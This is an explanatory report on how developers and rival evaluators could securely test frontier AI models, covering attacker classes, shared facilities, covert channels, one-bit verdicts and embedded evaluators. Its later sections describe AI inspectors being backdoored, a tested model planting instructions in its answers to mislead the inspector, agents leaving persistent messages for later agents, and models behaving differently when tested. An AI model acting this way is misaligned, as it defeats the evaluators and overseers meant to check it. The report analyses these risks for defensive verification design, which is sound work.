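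No facility can block every route against every attacker, so the parties have to decide which attackers they want to keep out. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money they can devote to a single operation. Tlaie and Farrell used these classes to map the threats to a remote evaluation.

| Class | Comparable to | Budget | Example from Tlaie and Farrell |
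|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Querying the interface to learn about the model |
| OC2 | One capable professional, working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Tricking an evaluator into revealing login details |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Finding login details that an evaluator stored carelessly |
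| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support, working for a year | Up to $10 million | Exploiting known but unrepaired flaws in the test platform |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with decades of state-built infrastructure, working for years | Up to $1 billion | Using side channels, or infiltrating the evaluator's systems to steal weights |

A second scale on the map, from I1 to I5, shows how much each leak depends on intent. An access key posted by accident is at I1, and state espionage is at I5. Accidental leaks deserve attention even in a friendly evaluation, because a partner's good intentions do not prevent them.

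The placements are judgements, and some seem to overstate how capable an attacker must be. Tlaie and Farrell put reverse engineering of a model's architecture at OC4, but Carlini and colleagues found the width of a commercial model for less than $200. Carlini's team was highly skilled, but less skilled people can copy a published method. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers could do but much less about OC4 and OC5, and side channels were among the most disputed points. They judged eight of the 38 routes to be infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4, OC5 or both.

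If the developer is worried only about OC1 and OC2, it can reasonably offer token probabilities and fine-tuning over a remote connection, with conventional precautions such as query limits and accounts that expire automatically. The evaluator might learn the model's width, but the weights would stay on the developer's servers.

OC3 includes insiders, such as a dishonest member of the evaluator's staff. To guard against such a person, the developer should not let raw activations or gradients leave in bulk. The evaluator can still work with this data on machines the developer controls, or in a facility both parties trust, provided that only small results leave.

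A remote connection to a model's internals is hard to defend against OC4 and OC5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running finished models under threat from the most capable states. The design uses one-way data links and requires operators to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. An evaluator who wants to write a new program every hour could hardly work under those conditions. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations for security reasons, but in March 2025 they considered them unfeasible as a general arrangement because states might see them as espionage and no international body existed to oversee them. They suggested voluntary visits in the meantime.

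When rival states test each other's models, the evaluator may belong to OC5. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure. A confidentiality agreement would not stop a rival government from using what it learned about the architecture. The developer could decide for each secret whether it can tolerate a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable to protect weights against OC4 and training methods only against OC2, if the developer thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

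The evaluator has less room to compromise. The developer's government would need to extract only 180 KB to get the test questions, and it may have built or supplied the machines that read them. In that case, the evaluator would have to inspect or replace those machines, or withhold its most sensitive questions.

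## How can both sides come to trust the building?

If the developer might have supplied or altered the machines that process the test questions, the evaluator will want a say in every stage of the facility's life. The developer will want the same, because its model weights will be in the building. Harack and colleagues describe in some detail how two rivals could oversee a shared building, starting with the choice of site.

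### Choosing a site

Each side would feel safest with the facility on its own soil, because the host state decides which people and equipment may enter, can listen for signals coming out, and can send in troops. The evaluator has to worry about stolen questions and forged results if the developer's country hosts, and the developer's weights are at risk if the evaluator's country does. Foreign guards help only a little, because the host can still storm the building, just as it can storm an embassy guarded by the country that runs it.

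Harack and colleagues therefore favour a third country without strong ties to either side. Both parties would help to guard the building, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The host could still seize the building, so each party might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that can store data, without asking the other. This would destroy only copies of the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. However, a developer that expected a bad result could end the test this way, so the agreement would probably have to treat an unexplained wipe as a failure. Having several facilities in different countries would keep any one host from threatening a shutdown to win concessions.

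Tlaie and Farrell judge on-site evaluation preferable to remote testing but not yet feasible, because of legal and political obstacles. They want governments to create an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A neutral host does not remove the obstacles, but a company and its own government's testing institute can avoid most of them.

### Building and equipping it

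A new building is easier to trust than an old one, because inspectors would have to examine every inch of the old one. The IAEA reviews the designs of nuclear plants and visits them during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres. In an evaluation facility, inspectors might look for a concealed cable or a room with a second computer that could feed the evaluator false answers.

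Both sides then compare the equipment with an agreed list and take apart a random sample. The evaluator could try to bring in a machine with a hidden transmitter, or the developer one that falsifies results, so neither should be able to choose which of its machines the other side takes apart. Harack and colleagues expect the inspectors to learn little beyond the layout, the equipment and the cabling.

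Tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a machine since the inspection. A seal can be as simple as glue mixed with glitter. Both sides photograph the random pattern, which an intruder would struggle to recreate. Cameras, sound detectors, radar and accelerometers can also reveal that someone has moved or opened a machine. If each sensor has its own cryptographic key, an intruder has to fool all of them at once.

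Unlike seals, sensors can endanger the developer's secrets. A meter that reads an AI chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data from the computation, even when the chip is running a trusted execution environment. Readings combined over a longer period do not pose the same danger. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future, and would also have cameras, sensors or guards watch the hardware.

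### From delivery to deletion

Inspectors would be busiest during construction. Afterwards they would return to make random checks, to answer a demand from either side, and to watch equipment being replaced. AI chips fail often, so repairs would give both sides regular opportunities to bring in an altered part. An inspector could watch every repair, but nobody has worked out how much this would slow the facility down. Guards from both sides would control the entrances, under rules that must cover the information people remember as well as the items they carry.

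The developer delivers the model in encrypted form and sends the decryption key separately, locked so that only one specific machine can use it. Anyone who steals the model in transit cannot read it. The evaluator can deliver its questions the same way. The developer could still cheat by delivering a weaker model, and guards would not be able to recognise it, so the evaluator also needs a cryptographic commitment to the right model.

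In Harack and colleagues' design, the test runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), using code that both sides have reviewed, and both sides see the results. An evaluator could hide information in a result, for example in the last digits of a number, where it would look like rounding noise. Shorter results leave less room for hidden information. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes the tightest limit on results, with air-gapped data centres that release only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance.

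When the test ends, each side wants its secrets erased from machines it may not control. One method is to fill all the memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. A machine that still held the model weights would not have room for all the random data, so it would answer wrongly or late. Cankaya estimates that this method takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of AI chips and hours for its solid-state drives. Experiments are at an early stage, and storage chips may have spare capacity that the method cannot reach. Destroying the drives would be more certain and would cost little compared with the value of the secrets on them.

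### Chips that nobody can inspect

Inspectors can check walls, cables and racks, but not the most important component, the AI chip. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. A laboratory can scan the chip with a microscope, stripping off each layer to reach the next. This might reveal the chip's design, but it destroys the chip, and there is no known way to prove that another chip is identical to it.

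Destroying a sample of chips helps only against tampering on a large scale. Suppose that a facility has 10,000 chips and inspectors destroy 300 at random. If someone has altered 1% of the chips, the chance of destroying at least one altered chip is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If someone has altered only one of 10,000 chips, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. The sample would cost $9 million at $30,000 per chip, the price that Baker and colleagues use for NVIDIA's H100. One altered chip may be enough for an attacker if it gives access to a group of machines that handle unencrypted weights.

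The laboratory might also miss the alteration. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. It calls such changes nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing research suggesting that layer-by-layer inspection might find such changes.

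Two rivals could instead make the chips together, each watching the other. But this would expose the trade secrets of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips, and their governments would probably object. Older and simpler chips are easier to inspect, but they are much slower. Cankaya advises against trying to develop AI chips that both sides can trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

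### Designs that need no shared chip

In Baker and colleagues' trusted clusters, each side controls what it worries about most. The evaluator supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the room around them. It blocks outgoing cables and radio signals, if necessary with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that stops radio waves). It also watches the operators and their screens, and searches people as they leave. The developer doesn't need to trust the computers, because it relies on the room to contain its weights. It also limits how much data leaves, and if it knows which tests the evaluator will run, it can check whether the outgoing data matches what it expects.

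This suits an evaluator who wants to retrain the model and explore, since the evaluator runs the machines. The developer may find it hard to accept, because a rival's computers would hold a readable copy of the weights. The evaluator also needs computers it trusts. A country that cannot make fast AI chips might have to buy them from the developer's country. It could imitate such a chip in software on its own hardware, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

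Cankaya proposes a sealed evaluation area inside the developer's own data centre, possibly as small as three server racks. It contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the evaluator and one by a third party. The clusters come from different suppliers and use different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all three. Every cluster does the same calculation, and a result leaves the area only if all their outputs match.

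Both sides have to trust only parts that are simple enough to inspect. Data arrives over optical fibre, and a splitter made of fused glass strands sends an identical copy to each cluster. Inspectors can examine the splitter under a microscope. To keep data from flowing backwards, the sending end of a link has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser.

Within its own cluster, each party relies on a small, simple device that it trusts completely. The device passes the heavy computation to ordinary AI chips, which nobody has to trust. For example, to check that a model gave a certain answer, the device sends the chips the question without the answer, then compares their output with the answer. A corrupted chip cannot fake a match because it hasn't been given the answer.

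Results leave through the developer's equipment, which converts the light signal into an electrical one and back, then sends it on in batches or at random times. This removes anything that the evaluator's machines might have hidden in the light or the timing. A copy returns to the evaluator's machines, which can confirm that the developer changed nothing. A machine rigged to give a wrong answer can still leak one bit, because the clusters' answers then differ and the evaluator sees that the result is missing. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on how many such failures to tolerate before they investigate.

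The clusters' results also have to match exactly, but computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The developer therefore has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together, so that other hardware can reproduce the arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with four billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed.

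Cankaya designed the evaluation area mainly to check records of what a developer's chips have done. It would suit fixed tests better than exploration. The trusted devices can reject any program unless both sides have signed it, and only a short result in an agreed form comes out. An institute that retrained a model by trial and error would face much the same approval problem as in a TEE, although it would not have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The design is still a working draft and has no prototype.

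| | Neutral data centre | Trusted cluster | Cankaya's evaluation area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A third country | A room that the developer controls | Inside the developer's data centre |
| Whose computers | Shared machines that both sides inspect | The evaluator's | One set each for the developer, the evaluator and a third party |
| What protects the weights | TEEs and joint guards | The developer's control of the room | The developer's guards, shielding and checks on every result |
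| What prevents false results | Joint inspection and attestation | The evaluator's control of the computers | Agreement among all three clusters |
| Freedom to explore | Limited to what the developer lets assessors see | Greatest | Least |

### A bribed technician and a hidden transmitter

Suppose the evaluator's government bribes a technician who replaces broken parts, and he tries to leave with the weights on a memory card. In the neutral data centre, he first has to extract readable data from a TEE. Current TEEs offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware, so much depends on the guards and cameras.

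If a government bribes someone to smuggle a developer's model weights out of a trusted cluster on a memory card, it can set up the cluster's computers, which it owns, to copy the weights onto the card. The developer then has to catch the person copying them or find the card at the door, and its guards may have taken bribes too. Baker and colleagues reply that developers already accept this risk in their own data centres. But a thief has more to overcome there, because the developer also controls the computers.

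Someone could copy data from the evaluator's machines in Cankaya's evaluation area onto a memory card just as easily. However, the tests run automatically, so the technician rarely has a reason to go in, and guards can watch three racks more closely than a hall full of machines. Cankaya also suggests using inspectors from varied backgrounds who watch one another.

The evaluation area has a clearer advantage if the developer bribes the technician to make a dangerous model look safe. In a trusted cluster, the technician has to corrupt one set of computers, although the evaluator guards them, whereas in the evaluation area he has to make both the evaluator's cluster and the third party's cluster give the same false result. If he corrupts only one, no result is released and the disagreement prompts an investigation.

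Suppose a supplier has hidden a transmitter in a power supply, and it sends data out along the building's power cables at five kilobits per second. That is far too slow to steal a large model's weights, but fast enough to leak a description of its architecture. Cankaya's cross-checks cannot catch the transmitter, because it does not use the link that carries the results. A Faraday cage alone does not stop it either, because the power cable has to pass through the cage. All three designs would need filters on the power lines, and probably also sensors to detect unexpected signals or jammers to drown them out.

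Without trusted chips, the walls therefore matter more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals, except in classified facilities. Suitable power filters exist, but according to Cankaya, manufacturers assemble and test them mostly by hand. This would make it hard to protect many large data centres quickly, but it matters much less for three racks.

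The small evaluation area needs a stricter limit on leaks. Cankaya would tolerate a slow leak from the developer's ordinary servers, where the main concern is that the developer might use them secretly. In the evaluation area, the evaluator's own programmable machines handle the weights, and leaking even a few bits could matter.

### Monitoring an air-gapped site

An air gap helps keep secrets in, but it also cuts off outsiders who want to know that the building is still secure. A live camera feed would reassure both governments, but it would also give a spy a connection to the outside. If the cameras stay behind the air gap, someone has to check that nobody has tampered with them. Harack and colleagues leave this problem open. They note that a facility with a network connection can handle the problem more directly, by specifying which kinds of data may leave and controlling them closely.

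As a compromise, sensors could send nothing except an alarm, as Cankaya proposes for monitoring the developer's servers. But the timing of an alarm can carry information. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a dishonest sensor that sounds the alarm in a chosen second conveys

log₂ 86,400 ≈ 16 bits

The most basic details of a model's architecture fit in less than 50 bits, so three or four false alarms could reveal them. If the sensor could report only once a day, at a fixed time, it would convey at most one bit a day. But an intruder might then have almost a day before anyone outside found out.

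Staff from both sides could avoid this delay by watching from inside the building. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, like those the IAEA uses. The staff would still need a way to report a problem. Harack and colleagues mention using flags visible from far away to send test verdicts out of an air-gapped facility. A flag could also serve as an alarm.

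### Cost, lead time and SL5

Cankaya aims for the complete verification system, which includes the evaluation area, to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Installation should take weeks or months, which is much shorter than Scher and Thiergart's rough estimate of one to six years for a mutually trusted data centre. Cankaya's draft also leaves basic questions open, such as how to power the evaluation area securely.

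Harack and colleagues think preparations for verifying rules on AI would have to start at least a year ahead, and perhaps a few years. They point to the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Engineers began developing the equipment to verify it years before the two governments signed.

Some of the necessary security work is already under way for other reasons. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for Security Level 5 (SL5), meaning protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable states (the attackers in RAND's class OC5). Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities.

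The SL5 Task Force (2026), the non-profit group behind the standard, wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its more than 50 participants include people with backgrounds in AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group published the first version of the standard in March 2026. This version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because these need years of planning. Its target date of 2028 or 2029 has changed little since a talk by Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, which gave a period of three years.

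Chips are a problem for SL5 as well. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in a separate processor for some of their protection, and that commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on AI data centre security. It scheduled talks at a July 2026 workshop on SL5, on a RAND standard for the less demanding SL3, and on a government framework (NIST, 2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that NIST has since released a draft analysis of the threats to these data centres and the gaps in their defences.

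These efforts mainly help an owner keep everyone else out. An SL5 building could protect the weights from the evaluator's government, but it would not by itself give the evaluator a reason to believe the results. The evaluator would need the owner's permission to inspect the building, and a rival's inspectors might learn how to attack it. A company could probably accept this risk with an evaluator from its own country. Two rival governments could reuse the shielding, power filters and staffing rules, but they would do better to build a separate facility together than to open one that already holds either side's other secrets.

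## Can inspectors work inside without carrying secrets out?

Inspectors who test a model inside a shared facility will remember what they learn there, and a search at the exit cannot detect it. Harack and colleagues point out that two parties can wipe a computer's memory and check that the data is gone, but cannot do the same to a person. An inspector who has seen an unusual training method could describe it to the evaluator's government years later, on purpose or in casual conversation. The inspector may also know the evaluator's secret test questions, which the developer's government might pay to obtain.

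### How much to leave to people

Harack and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from full automation to free human inquiry. Under full automation, a program that both sides have reviewed does all the testing, and nobody sees the model or the questions. With a little more human involvement, a person steps in when a result looks suspicious or the evaluator disputes it. People could also take part in every test but see only selected data or summary figures. With free inquiry, inspectors look at whatever they think is relevant, using any tools they like.

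Letting people see more increases the developer's risk of leaked secrets but reduces the evaluator's risk of missing a danger. A program checks only what its programmers thought of, so it may pass a dangerous model. An inspector can investigate something unexpected, but may also remember confidential details after leaving.

Harack and colleagues give four reasons for involving people anyway. People can fill in while automated tests are still immature, and they can form an overall judgement, whereas each program checks one narrow point. They can also use their knowledge of the context to challenge the programs' results, and they can investigate when a program raises an alarm or the evaluator suspects cheating.

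People help most in evaluations by choosing the next experiment, and to choose well they have to see the results of the last one. For example, Taylor and colleagues' blue team exposed the model Cedar by deciding to fine-tune it on one worked answer. Harack and colleagues doubt that a person looking at something as large as a finished model would notice much that the tools had missed. They expect people to be more useful with small documents, such as a developer's plan for running a model. This seems too pessimistic about evaluations, because people can choose useful experiments even though nobody can read a trillion weights.

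### One bit per judgement

In Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre, the developer agrees beforehand to what each inspector may see. The inspector studies that material and sends both sides one bit per judgement, such as a yes or no on whether the model complies with an agreement. The evaluator learns the verdict but not how the inspector reached it.

This protects the developer well while the inspector is inside. Someone who gives 12 verdicts in a month can send at most 12 bits, enough to pick out one of 2¹² = 4,096 possible messages. Describing even the most basic details of a model's architecture takes almost 50 bits. An inspector who used the verdicts as a code would also have to choose them to fit the message, whatever the tests found, so the evaluator would lose the real test results.

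Limiting each verdict to one bit requires supporting rules. If inspectors can choose when to send a verdict, they can hide information in the timing, so verdicts should leave at fixed times. Declining to answer is a third message, which raises the maximum from 1 bit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The parties also have to cap the number of verdicts.

The cap makes it hard to steer a test from outside. Suppose the evaluator's specialists work remotely, sending in one set of training examples after another and receiving one bit each time, indicating whether the model still refuses. After 50 rounds, the replies could have leaked a basic description of the architecture. Whoever does the trial and error therefore has to work inside the facility, where the intermediate results can stay.

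The evaluator loses a good deal when inspectors may not give reasons. Suppose it believes there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and knows that its inspectors wrongly fail 10% of harmless models. If they detect 80% of dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance of danger to

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

If they detect only 40%, the chance after a pass is still

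(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

The evaluator receives the same bit in both cases. A written report would help it tell them apart, for instance if the inspectors admitted in it that they had run out of time, as Taylor and colleagues' team did with the model Oak. Without a report, the evaluator has to measure the detection rate in advance by giving its inspectors practice models, some with a hidden ability, though the real model may be harder to inspect than any of these.

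A bare pass-or-fail verdict is also a problem for the developer, which cannot tell from a fail what to repair and has no evidence to contest. The evaluator's government could not show other countries why it was accusing a rival.

The parties could allow slightly more detailed reports. A report chosen from an agreed list of 16 carries only four bits, and could distinguish a pass after every planned test from a pass with half the tests unfinished, or a failure on biology from a failure on hacking. But 12 such reports add up to 48 bits, so the parties would have to accept fewer reports or a greater risk to the architecture. Free-text reasons would be riskier still. A checker could read them before release, as staff do in secure facilities for confidential statistics, but might not recognise a secret hidden in ordinary prose.

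### The information barrier

Nuclear arms control has a precedent for the single yes or no. An inspector who wants to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a warhead can measure the radiation coming from it, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and displays only a pass or a fail. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway developed one that tests for weapons-grade plutonium and shows a green or red light. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so Britain could not share the full measurement.

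The two sides have the same worries as a developer and an evaluator. The warhead's owner needs to know that the device hides the measurement, and the inspector that the green light is not always on. Both are easier to check if the device is simple, because each side can take a copy apart. The inspector can also test the device on samples with known contents, much as an evaluator could test its inspectors on practice models.

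A dangerous ability in a model is harder for the device to detect than plutonium. Plutonium gives off the same gamma rays whether or not anyone is measuring them, and a few fixed criteria are enough to identify it, whereas a model may behave differently during a test and there is no agreed signature of a dangerous ability. An information barrier therefore suits the last step of an evaluation, such as comparing a score with a limit. It does not help inspectors work out which test to run, and they are let in mainly to do that.

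### After the inspectors leave

The one-bit rule no longer applies once an inspector goes home. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors who have seen sensitive material might accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, they might live and work for years at a site with no outside connection, which the developer would check. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations but keep it as a last resort for a dispute that might otherwise destroy an important agreement. To waste less of their time, inspectors could see the most sensitive material early in their service and spend the rest on less sensitive cases.

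How long the restrictions should last depends on how quickly the secrets lose their value. If the computing power a model needs keeps halving about every eight months as techniques improve, it falls to an eighth in two years, so a two-year-old training method that an inspector remembers may no longer be much of an advantage. Knowledge about biological weapons becomes outdated more slowly, so an inspector who has read the evaluator's questions about them might have to keep quiet for decades.

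An employment ban makes it harder to disguise a payment for secrets as a salary, but it does not stop anyone from talking. Isolation would work better, but few leading researchers would volunteer for it, and the evaluator needs skilled people to produce meaningful verdicts.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently let outside evaluators work on their premises under much looser rules. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions about the risks. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools,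 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. It cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that OpenAI made in November with METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Depending on the evaluation, the organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and snapshots of models in training, and talk to the staff responsible. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it goes, within the agreed access, according to the plan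 quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training snapshots, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected in-house tests, past transcripts |
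| What the company may remove from reports | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected its conclusions |

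Inspectors on site can learn things that testing the finished model cannot show. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

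OpenAI's terms let it keep most of the control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the evaluators, supplies their devices and decides on each request for more access. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

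OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says it did not get it. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's study, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

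### What readers lose without the evidence

In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but it could report only its conclusions and not most of its reasons. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR spent August to October studying test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewing researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

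METR had to weigh evidence of very uneven quality to reach this conclusion. In informal polls, for example, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these estimates little weight. Faster staff also don't necessarily make the models improve 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run. A fixed program would struggle to weigh evidence like this.

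Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of the missing material in general terms, but it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". When a British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the full report. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

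A one-bit verdict would have given the committee even less information. If the agreed question had been whether Anthropic's research had become at least twice as fast, the answer based on one of the company's leading indicators would have been no, because METR calculated that the indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would be more informative than "less than two". When an estimate is this uncertain and this close to the threshold, a yes or no mostly reflects where the parties happened to set it.

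### Why rival states could not copy these terms

METR limits what its staff know. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This matters more now that METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, because each company's secrets would be valuable to the other. The precautions are mainly meant to prevent leaks in conversation and through computer systems, although limiting who knows what also reduces the harm a dishonest employee could do.

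None of this would reassure a government that expected an evaluator in METR's role to report to a rival intelligence service. Leaking secrets could damage METR's reputation, and courts can enforce its contracts. But a rival state can order its inspector to describe everything he or she saw, and may reward the inspector for doing so. A cooling-off period, which OpenAI's protocols include, prevents some conflicts of interest between companies, but it cannot stop a government from debriefing its inspector immediately.

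The evaluator would object to the terms too. If its inspectors worked on the developer's devices, the developer could read their questions. If the developer could approve every inspector, it could turn away the most skilled ones. A formal confirmation from the developer's staff would be worth little if their government could order them to lie. Huawei let British evaluators examine its code and stood to lose sales if they found it untrustworthy, but a rival government may have nothing comparable to lose.

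Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if OpenAI removes details from the public version. Rival states would need a similar body that both sides trusted with the full evidence, but its members, like the inspectors, could carry secrets out.

The right to report a refusal is easier to transfer. If inspectors could say "the developer refused a test we needed", they would reveal almost nothing about the model, and a developer could no longer get a clean pass by blocking the difficult tests. The list of permitted reports could include this statement.

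### AI inspectors

An AI inspector might be able to explore as freely as a person, but with a memory that both sides can erase. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two parties jointly build an "evaluations bot" to run the tests. The bot could try one set of training examples, read the model's answers, change the examples and try again, all inside the facility. It would then release its verdict, and the parties would delete everything else.

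Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) develop a more general version in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*. Two parties give their secrets to an AI model that both trust, and it returns only what they agreed it could reveal. For instance, two research groups could find out whether they were working on the same idea without describing it to each other. The model must keep no memory between uses, and explicit rules must control its inputs and outputs. Cryptography can solve some of these problems with a mathematical guarantee, but it is too slow for large computations and needs an exactly defined question. An AI model can handle a vague question, but the parties then depend on its competence and good behaviour.

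An AI inspector could leave notes that remain after its session ends, in a log, a test file or the weights of a model it had fine-tuned. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, one agent left messages that later agents found and used. To erase the inspector, the parties would have to wipe every place it could write to, but methods for proving that a storage drive is empty are still at an early stage.

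Erasable memory also makes an inspector easier to test. A human team remembers earlier practice models and gets tired, whereas an AI inspector can start each trial from the same state. This would let the parties measure its detection rate before they rely on it. The margin of error would be up to about 13 percentage points either way with 56 practice models, the number in Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench, and about 3 with 1,000. These figures apply only to hidden abilities like those in the practice models.

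### Whose judgement, and who can fool it?

Deletion protects the secrets but does not ensure that the verdict is correct. The evaluator has to trust the inspector not to pass a dangerous model, and the developer has to trust it not to fail a harmless one. Either side could use the joint project to plant a backdoor, for example by training the inspector to approve any model that uses a certain rare phrase. Deeper access makes backdoors easier to find, but nobody can yet prove that a large model has none.

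Building the inspector together could also expose how each side trains its models. The parties could avoid this by starting from a model whose weights are already public, but the developer could then run its own copy and adjust its secret model until the inspector passed it. If the evaluator secretly modified the inspector to prevent this, the developer would no longer know what it was letting in. The parties might instead agree on a dozen public models and pick a few at random on the day of the inspection. That would make it harder for the developer to tune its model in advance, but it would not help against a trick that works on all of them.

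The model under test could also fool the inspector, which has to read the model's answers. An answer might contain an instruction to stop testing or a persuasive but false explanation for a suspicious result. The evaluator could try something similar by hiding an instruction in the test files that tells the inspector to encode the model's architecture in its verdicts. A strict cap on outgoing bits limits how much this trick could leak, but the evaluator has no comparable protection if the model fools the inspector.

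Experiments from 2026 do not yet justify relying on an AI inspector alone. AuditBench's investigator found the hidden behaviour in 58.0% of runs at best. Even that figure is generous, because one right guess out of ten counted as a success, and an inspector that made ten accusations against every model would be useless. A stronger investigator would probably do better, but this one was easily misled by false confessions.

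Treutlein and colleagues had better results when a person worked with an auditing agent, and together they caught all three saboteurs. This is encouraging, but three cases are too few to estimate the detection rate well. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, whereas a rival's model might.

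A facility could divide the work similarly. The AI inspector would read the activations and the thousands of answers, while a human inspector would see only scores and short standard reports and decide what to try next. The human would then learn few secrets, but could be misled whenever the AI inspector was. Both sides would also need to confirm that the AI inspector running in the facility was exactly the one they had built and tested. A trusted execution environment can provide that check through attestation.

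## How does a trusted execution environment protect both sides?

Chip makers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect one customer from the company whose computers it rents. For example, a hospital can process patient records in a cloud data centre without letting the cloud company's administrators read them. An evaluation has two customers who also distrust each other, so the TEE has to run software that both of them accept.

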